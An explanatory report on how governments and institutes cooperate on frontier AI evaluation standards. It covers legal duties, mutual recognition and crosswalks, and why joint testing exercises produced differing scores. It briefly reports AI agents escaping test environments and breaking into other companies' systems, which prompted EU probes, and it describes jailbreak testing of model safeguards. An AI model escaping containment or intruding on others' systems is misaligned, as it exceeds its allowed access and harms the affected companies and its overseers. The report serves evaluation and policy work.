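# International cooperation on AI safety evaluation standards and its effect on compliance costs

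## Who tests advanced AI and which rules rely on the tests

International cooperation on AI safety evaluation standards is the attempt by governments, AI companies and independent testers in several countries to test advanced AI models by common rules. It grew out of the government testing bodies that the United Kingdom and the United States each announced in November 2023. Since then, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to assess their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The testing takes time and money, and a company that sells one model worldwide may have to report on it to several governments.

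### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a user can make it do. In an invented but typical case, a government wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computers with little human help. That question is too broad to test directly, so the evaluators measure how often the model gets into a practice network with a known weakness. They build forty such networks and put a secret string of characters in each, in a file that only a successful intruder could open. They give the model a command line, some instructions and a limit on how much text it may generate, and let it try each network ten times. A program checks whether the model has returned the right string. If the model succeeds in 132 of the 400 attempts, its score is 33%.

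That number means little until someone compares it with a threshold, the test result or capability level at which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards. Suppose the developer has set its threshold at 50%. At 33% it can go ahead. Now suppose a second team tests the same model with better instructions and three times as much text, and the model succeeds in 208 attempts, or 52%. The developer must now act, because the second team did more capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and computing budget to measure what a model can really do. An evaluation standard is a rule, either voluntary or legally binding, that settles such choices in advance by fixing how evaluators design, run, score or report a test.

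Governments want these tests because nobody can tell what a model is able to do from its code. The countries at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, declared that the capabilities of the most advanced models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, this led a White House otherwise hostile to AI regulation to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. In June, the White House settled for a voluntary scheme.

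### Who does the testing

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run most evaluations themselves. They have complete access to their models and decide when to release them. They also benefit from good results, which is why the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's rules, says companies should not "grade their own homework".

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model but is neither its developer nor a regulator. One example is METR, a research nonprofit in California. These evaluators are independent and often have specialist skills, but they have no power to demand access. Their findings depend on how long the developer gives them before release, and on whether it provides a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. In the example above, a model that refuses to help with a break-in will score near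 zero, regardless of what it is capable of.

Institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all had technical staff inside government, a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Most institutes therefore test models only when developers invite them to. CSIS reported that CAISI has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Foreign institutes are in an even weaker position because on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred anyone who is not a US citizen from accessing two Anthropic models,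 Mythos and Fable.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, represents the EU among the institutes and also enforces the EU's AI Act. This gives it powers over developers that institutes without a regulatory role lack. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Office may test a model. It can require access through the ordinary programming interface, as well as access to the source code, the servers that host the model and the weights, which are the numbers set in training that define the model. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. It can appoint outside experts after checking whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model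 off the market on an initial finding of infringement.

Standards bodies write technical rules that others cite. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish voluntary international standards, including a series on AI. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards that companies can use to show that they meet EU law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does measurement science and publishes guidance for the US government. CAISI is part of NIST.

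### The Network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. AI companies made voluntary promises at the same summit in a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The institutes followed up on the governments' statement that November by launching the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

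In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The UK government's press release on the meeting, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a renewed focus on measurement and announced that the UK would coordinate the Network. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The members have agreed on some testing practices, but the Network cannot require members to follow them, and most members could not require developers to do so.

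### What the law requires

Three sets of rules matter most for the largest developers: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act states its duties for the most capable models broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet them. The two state laws are very similar. The table draws mainly on a comparison that METR updated on 28 July 2026. It gives model size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

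| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP; the AI Office can add or exempt models | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only with annual revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
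| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same weapons; autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | As in California |
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluations before release, with lighter ones at set points in development | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises | As in California, with a more detailed framework |
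| Reporting on a model | Detailed report to the AI Office before release; public summary only where needed | Public report at release; summaries of risks from internal use to the state every three months | As in California |
| Reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators for each new model, with exceptions | Optional; the developer discloses how far it used them | As in California |
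| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | Similar to California |

The American size cut-off is ten times the European one. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American cut-off in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two. Both counts are probably low, because leading developers have mostly stopped publishing how much computing power they use. The harm thresholds also differ. The American laws concern catastrophes, meaning more than 50 people dead or injured or over $1 billion in damage, while in the EU a single death can count as a serious incident.

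None of the three regimes names a particular test or a pass mark. Under SB 53, a developer writes and publishes its own framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and faces fines for not following it. The Code sets more requirements for method. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps a human among the accepted approaches. Developers must also sort risks into measurable tiers of their own choosing before they test, and leave a safety margin in case the tests miss some of what the model can do. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that providers determine how much risk is acceptable, and the Code only stops them from changing that level at the last minute. Two developers could therefore get the same 33% on the same break-in test and reach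 opposite decisions while both complying with the Code.

The Network has a small role in this system. A developer that signs the Code must list the risks its model might pose, and must consult guidance from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel or the Network (under its old name), where there is an official endorsement. This requirement covers which risks to look for but not how to test for them.

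Legislators have fought hardest over outside review. New York's bill originally required independent evaluation, but the final text does not. California's legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. Illinois kept a version of it in SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to METR, that auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures but is not required to judge whether the model is safe.

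Sources disagree on whether the EU's AI Act requires outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. According to CSIS, the Act calls for evaluation that can be internal or external, and the duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice. The Code exempts a developer if the new model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Where the duty applies, the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release and repeating outside testing of the most capable models at least every six months.

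Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that refuse must still comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, quote guidelines in which the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and warns of more requests for information and for access to their models. No published decision has settled whether a non-signatory could lawfully skip outside testing altogether.

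Signing the Code does not guarantee that regulators will treat a company as compliant. CSET wrote in 2025 that the Code offered a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company following it was obeying the law. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no such presumption. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

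The omnibus delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, largely because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. For uses such as recruitment, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The National Law Review noted that the omnibus did not change the timetable for the general-purpose models that this testing concerns. The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. That includes any conformity assessment (the procedure that shows whether a product or organisation meets a requirement) that the law requires an outside body to carry out.

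The AI Office has begun to use its powers, so far by requesting information. It sent developers its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists developers' use of independent evaluators among the subjects covered. The Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January.

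### One model, several governments

From January 2027, a large developer with a new model must give the AI Office a detailed report, with outside evaluations in most cases, and publish a report on its assessment of catastrophic risk under California and New York law. CAISI and the UK institute may also want to run their own tests before release. Much of this testing and reporting covers the same few questions, such as whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The three laws don't require a developer to repeat a test for each report, so one good result could go into all of them, provided that each authority trusts how the evaluators got it.

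Governments could build that trust through harmonisation, in which several jurisdictions adopt the same rule, or through mutual recognition, in which they accept each other's tests or certificates even where their rules differ. Either should reduce compliance cost, which is the money, staff time and delay a developer spends to meet a rule and prove it has done so, beyond what it would have spent anyway. The size of the saving depends on whether a developer must prove the same thing several times and whether agreement between evaluators would prevent this, neither of which is clear.

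## What it means for evaluation standards to be consistent

Before two governments can harmonise their rules or recognise each other's tests, they have to decide what they are agreeing on. For an AI evaluation, that could be any of six things: what the terms mean, what a report contains, how evaluators run the test, how they score it, which scores require action, and what the developer must then do. Countries can agree on some of these and disagree on others, so saying that they share a standard is informative only if it's clear which of the six they share.

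### Six levels of agreement

Suppose two countries, A and B, test the same model's skill at cyberattacks by giving it ten attempts to break into each of forty practice networks.

Two evaluation standards are consistent in vocabulary when they define terms the same way, for example if both define a successful attack as opening a file that only an intruder could reach. Governments tend to start with vocabulary because agreeing on words commits them to little. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, Japan's institute matched its terminology with NIST's in April 2024 and moved on to concepts that September. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) found that standards bodies had also concentrated on terminology, were only beginning to address risk management, and had more to do on measurement and product testing.

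Evaluators can use the same terms and still mean different things. Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* that terms such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definition and are interpreted differently across legal systems, cultures and institutions. In the example, A might publish a single percentage while B publishes a log of every attempt. Readers of A's report could not then tell whether A had counted the attempts in which the software crashed.

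The two countries therefore agree to report the score, the number of attempts, the instructions, the tools and the limit on how much text the model may generate. Readers can now see that A's 33% and B's 52% come from different instructions and text limits, but the shared format does not remove the gap between the scores.

Next they agree on the test procedure, using the same networks, instructions, tools and text limit. Leaving chance aside, the model now succeeds in 132 of 400 attempts in both countries. A reports the share of attempts that succeeded, which is 33%. B reports the share of networks that the model entered at least once, arguing that a real attacker needs only one success. If the 132 successes were spread over 26 of the 40 networks, B's score is 65%, and both figures are correct.

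Once A and B also agree on scoring, their results are comparable, so a difference between two results can be read as a difference between the models. If A tests one model and B tests another, the model with the higher score is the better attacker. The two countries can still disagree about the threshold. If A requires action at 50% and B at 30%, a score of 33% triggers action only in B.

Finally, even if both governments settle on 30%, they may differ on what the developer must do next. A might allow the model's release as soon as the developer has added safeguards, while B might also require an outside expert to check them first. The model would then go on sale weeks earlier in A than in B, although the two governments agree on everything about the test and on how dangerous the model is.

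The last two levels are the hardest because more evidence won't settle them. Engineers can find out which instructions bring out a model's full ability, but how much danger a country should accept, and how much delay it should impose to avoid that danger, are political questions. Because safety thresholds reflect values and appetite for risk, Fort considers them best suited to a small group of like-minded countries. For an agreement that includes both the United States and China, Fort suggests something more modest, such as plans for responding to incidents.

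Two governments could agree on the wording of a threshold before they have a common test. For example, they could declare a model dangerous once it can break into a well-defended network without help. But that would settle very little until someone chose which networks to test models on.

### Legal forms of agreement

Governments can write any of this into law or policy in several easily confused ways. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), by a coalition of European and American consumer groups, draws the basic distinction. Harmonisation turns two rules into one. Equivalence keeps both rules but treats them as the same, because they should produce similar results. Mutual recognition concerns the proof that a product meets a rule, and can rest on harmonised rules, equivalent rules or just the importing country's own. A crosswalk is weaker than any of these. It is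 only a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another.

The table applies each form to a developer that has already tested its model for country A and now wants to release it in country B.

| Form | What A and B agree | What the developer need not repeat | What it must still do for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Which parts of their frameworks correspond | Some reading and paperwork | Meet all of B's requirements and run all of B's tests |
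| Harmonisation | One rule replaces two | Designing a test and writing documents to a second specification | Repeat the test if B insists on its own testers |
| Equivalence | Meeting A's rule counts as meeting B's | Meeting a second rule | Show B that it met A's rule; meet any B rules outside the agreement |
| Mutual recognition of test results | B accepts a test report from A | Running that test again | Compare the result with B's threshold and act on it |
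| Mutual recognition of testing bodies | B lets approved testers in A check models against B's rules | Hiring a second tester and giving it access to the model | Have the model tested to B's rules wherever they differ from A's |

Harmonisation can apply to any of the six levels. A common reporting format and a common threshold both count as harmonisation, but the format saves only paperwork. A government that announces "harmonised AI testing" could mean either.

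Equivalence requires less work from legislators, since they don't have to rewrite any rules, but it leaves the developer less certain. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) notes that the importing country decides what counts as equivalent and may do so case by case. AI evaluation is not yet a well-defined area, and *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (OECD, 2016) expects equivalence agreements mainly in well-defined areas, such as organic food, and between countries that already regulate in similar ways.

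The most ambitious version is mutual recognition of the rules themselves, which lets a company sell in one country anything it may lawfully sell in the other. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both are part of much deeper economic integration, and the EU also has a court that can overrule national governments. The members of the Network have no comparable integration or court.

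The term "mutual recognition agreement", as trade officials usually use it, covers only testing bodies. Country B accepts that certain organisations in country A are competent and know B's rules, so it recognises their certificates without changing its own rules or safety goals. In the break-in example, one laboratory in A could run A's version of the test and then B's. The developer would avoid a second contract and a second round of security arrangements, but it would still pay for two tests. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, most of the cost of such trade barriers comes from differences between the rules, which traditional agreements do not change. In "enhanced" agreements, the parties align their rules first, so a single test can serve both markets.

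Recognising test results is closer to what AI developers want. *Safer together*, an essay written shortly before the Network first met, proposed that member institutes recognise each other's evaluations so that a model tested by one institute "can gain credibility across the entire network". However, a good result in an institute's voluntary test does not fulfil a legal duty anywhere. Recognition would also require some evidence that the institutes' methods measure the same thing. The OECD recommends recognising different test methods only where they prove equally appropriate.

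Mutual recognition is unnecessary where governments accept a company's own statement that it complies. In many industries, a manufacturer can declare in writing that its product meets the rules, without a certificate from anyone else. California's SB 53 works in much the same way, and a developer can send the results it publishes there to any other government that accepts such declarations. The OECD considers them sufficient for products that can do little damage and prefers stricter checks for dangerous ones. By that logic, they are poorly suited to catastrophic risk from AI. But they do keep duplication low. If legislators require outside testing, developers may have to repeat it in each jurisdiction unless governments recognize one another's results.

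### Foreign testers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a clause for recognising foreign testing bodies, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as AI that controls the safety of a lift. Some of these systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has approved to check products against EU law. *Article 39* in the European Commission's edition of the Act allows a body from outside the EU to do this work if the EU has an agreement with the body's home country. The body must also either meet Article 31's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

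This clause lets the EU recognize foreign testing bodies. They would check products against the AI Act itself, so their home countries would not need AI laws of their own. Recital 127 of the Act links the clause to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. It also says the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries.

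Article 39 does not help the developer of a general-purpose model that has to pass something like the break-in test. It is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while the duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39* shows, the Act also defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the requirements for such systems. A general-purpose model does not need a notified body's certificate. An agreement under Article 39 therefore could not oblige the AI Office to accept a British or American evaluation of a model.

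No agreement appears to exist that would bring Article 39 into use, even for high-risk systems. In 2023 the European Commission counted seven countries with which the EU had mutual recognition agreements: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. These agreements cover named types of product. According to the OECD, the agreement with Japan includes electrical products, telecommunications equipment and medicines. A new law such as the AI Act is not covered until both sides add it.

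Switzerland is the best test because its agreement is among the broadest. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), the agreement covers twenty product sectors and 76% of the industrial products Switzerland exports to the EU. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) found that the AI Act affects twelve of those sectors, including lifts, toys and medical devices, and that the agreement does not cover the Act's requirements. A Swiss body can now certify a lift for both markets. Once the high-risk rules apply to such products in August 2028, a lift with an AI safety system will need a second assessment from a body in the EU. The manufacturer will also have to appoint a representative there for the AI part and print the importer's address on the packaging.

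The AI Act cannot simply be added to the Swiss agreement, because the agreement depends on the two sides having equivalent product rules and Switzerland has no equivalent of the Act. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that the government plans to consult on a draft AI law in spring 2027, but that law will implement a Council of Europe convention, not the EU's rules. The EU has also refused to update the agreement since May 2021 because of a wider dispute over how Switzerland takes part in the single market, and Swiss medical devices have already lost their recognition as a result. A new package of treaties would oblige the two sides to keep the agreement up to date, but it has yet to take effect. The law firm CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention* describes an agreement on AI assessments only as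 something the two sides could add.

The EU would benefit from the extra testers. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reported that several member states were late in designating their own notified bodies, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

### The crosswalk between Singapore and the United States

The weakest form of agreement between two governments is a crosswalk, which maps one framework to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published one for their AI frameworks in October 2023. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), described it as the first such mapping that either government had completed with another. IMDA (2023) called it a step towards harmonisation that would "reduce industry's cost to meet multiple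 requirements".

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary self-assessment, with a checklist of processes and software for running technical tests. A crosswalk between the two lists NIST's categories in one column and the matching AI Verify processes in the other. A company that has documented a process for AI Verify can look up which of NIST's recommendations the same document supports.

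The American and Singaporean frameworks match only loosely. In NIST's first crosswalk (2023), one American category, on having risk policies in place, corresponds to processes under nine Singaporean headings, from transparency to human oversight. A second crosswalk, for generative AI, followed in May 2025 (NIST, 2025). It lists just over 200 actions that NIST suggests, each with its Singaporean counterparts. Nine of these actions correspond to the same AI Verify process, Safety 4.1.1. A company that has completed that process still has to work out how much of each action it has covered. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

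Neither crosswalk would help much with the break-in test. *Explaining the Crosswalk*, a guide to the 2023 version by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the two agencies did not map AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no matching tests. AI Verify also sets no thresholds and gives no pass or fail mark. The agreement therefore covers vocabulary and some of the documents a company keeps, but not the test procedure.

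The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to develop the toolkit, said the 2025 crosswalk would make it easier for companies to meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries". Since both frameworks are voluntary, the crosswalk can save a company some staff time but cannot free it from a legal duty. The foundation has since started accrediting companies that test AI systems, after checking their technical competence and finances. Another government could one day recognise those testers, much as Article 39 envisages. That would go further than the crosswalk, but the government would first need a rule that calls for outside testing.

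### Identical tests with different thresholds

Suppose countries A and B use the same break-in test and scoring method, but A requires action at 50% and B at 30%. Their testing standards are consistent, because a score of 33% means the same thing in both countries and either government could rely on the other's result. But calling the whole arrangement harmonised would be misleading, because their thresholds differ.

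The developer's savings depend first on whether B accepts A's report, which identical tests make easy to justify but don't guarantee. If B accepts it, the developer pays for 400 attempts instead of 800 and gives only one team access to the model. If B insists on repeating the test, the developer saves only the work of preparing for a second test design.

The different thresholds matter only for models that score between 30% and 50%, since a model below that range needs no action in either country and one above it needs action in both. For a model within the range, the developer must add safeguards for B, and it can either maintain two versions or release the safer one everywhere. If it releases only the safer version, B's threshold in effect applies in A as well.

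Toy makers have long faced a similar problem. Regulators test whether toys for young children break when pressed, but the OECD found that they use different forces. The EU requires 110 newtons, Australia and Japan 114, and the United States either 89 or 111.3 depending on the child's age, while Canada has no such test. A toy that survives 114 newtons should survive the lower forces too, so one test at that force could replace the others if regulators accept it. Unlike toy makers, AI evaluators don't need to know the strictest threshold before testing, because the break-in test produces a score that any government can compare with its own threshold.

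The reverse case, a common threshold with different procedures, is worse for the developer. Suppose A and B both set the threshold at 50% but keep their original procedures, so that A measures 33% and B measures 52%. The two countries then reach opposite decisions about the same model, and the developer has to pay for both tests because neither result can replace the other. A developer therefore gains more from a common procedure and scoring method than from a common threshold.

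For now, governments have little to disagree about on thresholds because developers still set their own. A company can therefore compare a test result with the same threshold wherever it releases the model. That would change if governments began to set thresholds themselves.

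## Whether two institutes testing the same model get the same result

A government that accepts a foreign test result trusts that its own evaluators would have reached a similar one. The Network has run three joint exercises relevant to that assumption. Only one, a pilot in late 2024, had several institutes test the same model separately and publish their scores side by side. The scores differed by up to nine points. In the later exercises, members mostly divided the work, so the results show what makes a score change but not how often two institutes would agree.

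### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then known, ran its pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested it on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The institutes mainly wanted to compare their methods, so they used questions that were easy for a good model and had little to do with danger. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

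The second exercise, from February 2025, had one half on languages and another on cybersecurity. The language half examined whether the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests work as well in Telugu or Korean as in English. Its results appeared in two publications that look like separate studies, but a notice from Japan AISI, *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, confirms that both describe the same tests. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) briefly summarizes the whole exercise. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results of the language half in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

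The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both halves of the exercise, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive data and the other on cybersecurity. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. The European AI Office was one of the three participants that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

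| Exercise | Models | Tests | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths; reading comprehension; a multilingual benchmark | English; fourteen languages in the multilingual benchmark | US, UK and Singapore; US alone for the multilingual benchmark |
| Second, February 2025: safeguards | Mistral Large; Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking | Ten | Singapore; Japan and Australia reran one language each |
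| Second: cybersecurity | Mistral Large | Cybench (40 hacking tasks); 13,000 prompts from France | English, with Japanese and Korean translations | UK |
| Third, July 2025: leaks and fraud | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | 156 tasks per language | Nine | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Third: cybersecurity | Two open models, both unnamed | Cybench; Intercode (79 easier hacking tasks) | English | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

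In the second exercise, human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across the languages. Both models stayed within roughly 10–15% of their English results in every language. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The agents in the third exercise did much worse, handling an average of 46% and 23% of tasks safely. The models and tasks had also changed, so the switch to agents may explain only part of the drop.

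The reruns by Japan and Australia come closest to repeating the pilot's comparison. Both used Singapore's settings on slightly different computing set-ups, but Vij and colleagues do not compare the scores in their main findings. Seah and colleagues likewise give the cybersecurity results by model and benchmark, not by institute. The Network does not appear to have published another joint test since. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, reported that members met in Seoul in July 2026 and issued guidance on testing.

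### Three institutes, one model

On GSM8K, the pilot's maths test, the American institute measured Llama's score at 96.4% and the Singaporean institute measured it at 89.9%, an error rate almost three times as high. The scores should have been nearly identical, because all three institutes showed Llama eight solved problems first and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight problems.

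The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together and found that they had used different programs to extract the model's final answer and set different limits on how much text it could write. If a program looks for the answer in the wrong place, or the model reaches the limit before giving it, a correct solution counts as a failure. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%, still 1.6 points below the American one, and the margins of error for those two scores did not overlap.

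A foreign government that received only Singapore's report would have had little reason to doubt the 89.9% figure. The fault was found because two other institutes had run the same test.

There were no faults in the testing on SQuAD2.0, in which the model reads a passage and answers questions, some of which can't be answered from the passage. The institutes scored the answers with F1, a measure that rewards answers that are both complete and free of wrong material.

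| Institute | Solved examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed and tuned to the test | 82.7 |

The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points above the British one. Because the American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the results don't show how much each change contributed. All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The British score measures what the model does with a plain request, while the American one is closer to what the model can do. The institutes responded by reporting a range of scores across several approaches, and a foreign government would learn more from that range than from any of the three figures alone.

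### Prompts, sampling and repeated attempts

Better prompts raised scores in the pilot, but the agents in the third exercise scored lower with extra instructions. Seah and colleagues call the two models in the cybersecurity tests E and F. On Intercode, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts with the basic prompt, 62.0% when told to reason at greater length, and 62.8% with step-by-step instructions and a solved example. Model F's success rates with the same three prompts were 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8%. A statistical analysis of all the variations together found no significant effect from the prompts. An institute therefore can't assume a prompt that worked for one model and test will work for another.

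Evaluators also choose how randomly the model picks each word, mainly through a setting called temperature. A higher temperature produces more varied text. South Korea tried eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 on one of the models in the fraud and leakage tests, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference. In the cybersecurity tests, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest temperature, 0.55, and the highest, 1.15. The model tried many more different commands at the higher setting, but fewer of them were productive. The report's closing recommendations name Model F as the model sensitive to temperature, which contradicts the report's own analysis.

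Model F may have been steadier because its other settings stopped it from picking very unlikely words, while Model E had no such limits. So two institutes could report the same temperature and still run different tests. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) warns that even at a temperature of zero, outputs can vary because of how a provider processes requests in batches. It adds that the same model may have different capabilities at different hosting companies, for example because one has compressed it to save computing power.

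Some disagreement is due to chance, and repeated attempts reduce it. If two institutes each run the break-in test 400 times in exactly the same way and the model succeeds in about 33% of attempts, chance alone will rarely put their scores more than about 6.5 percentage points apart. Scores of 33% and 36% are therefore no reason to reject a foreign result, but scores of 33% and 52% mean the set-ups differed.

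In the third exercise, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. This is roughly as expected, since going from five attempts to ten should cut random error by only about 30%. Repetition matters most for tasks that a model can solve only some of the time, which made up 49% of Intercode tasks for Model E and 57% for Model F. For such tasks, the result also depends heavily on whether evaluators report the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of tasks solved at least once. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

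### Tools and faults in the test environment

Two institutes' results can differ for more reasons when they test an agent, because the result also depends on the software around the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variance.

In the third exercise, the agents could run commands through one tool and Python programs through another. When the evaluators removed either tool, success rates fell slightly. The models usually worked around the missing tool, for instance by starting Python from the command line, but this took a lot of extra text. Without the Python tool, text use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The limit on text was high enough to allow much of this increase. With a lower limit,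 removing the same tool could have made the models look far less capable.

Faults in the test can have a similar effect. One Intercode task gave the name of a file the model had to open as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file that a person could download in an ordinary browser but the agent could not reach from its test machine. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of those attempts might have failed anyway, and a stronger model could have worked around the problems. But if one institute fixes its test machines and another doesn't, they will get different scores from the same model and tasks.

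### Computing budget

Evaluators limit how long an agent may work, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the third exercise, the institutes tried limits of 2.5 million and then 5 million tokens per attempt. The higher limit made almost no difference. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself, so extra tokens only led to more repetition.

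UK AISI's 2026 study *More compute, more capability* found that this no longer holds for the best models. The researchers raised the token budget in steps and recorded which tasks each model solved at each level. About 8% of the institute's own cyber tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. One simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

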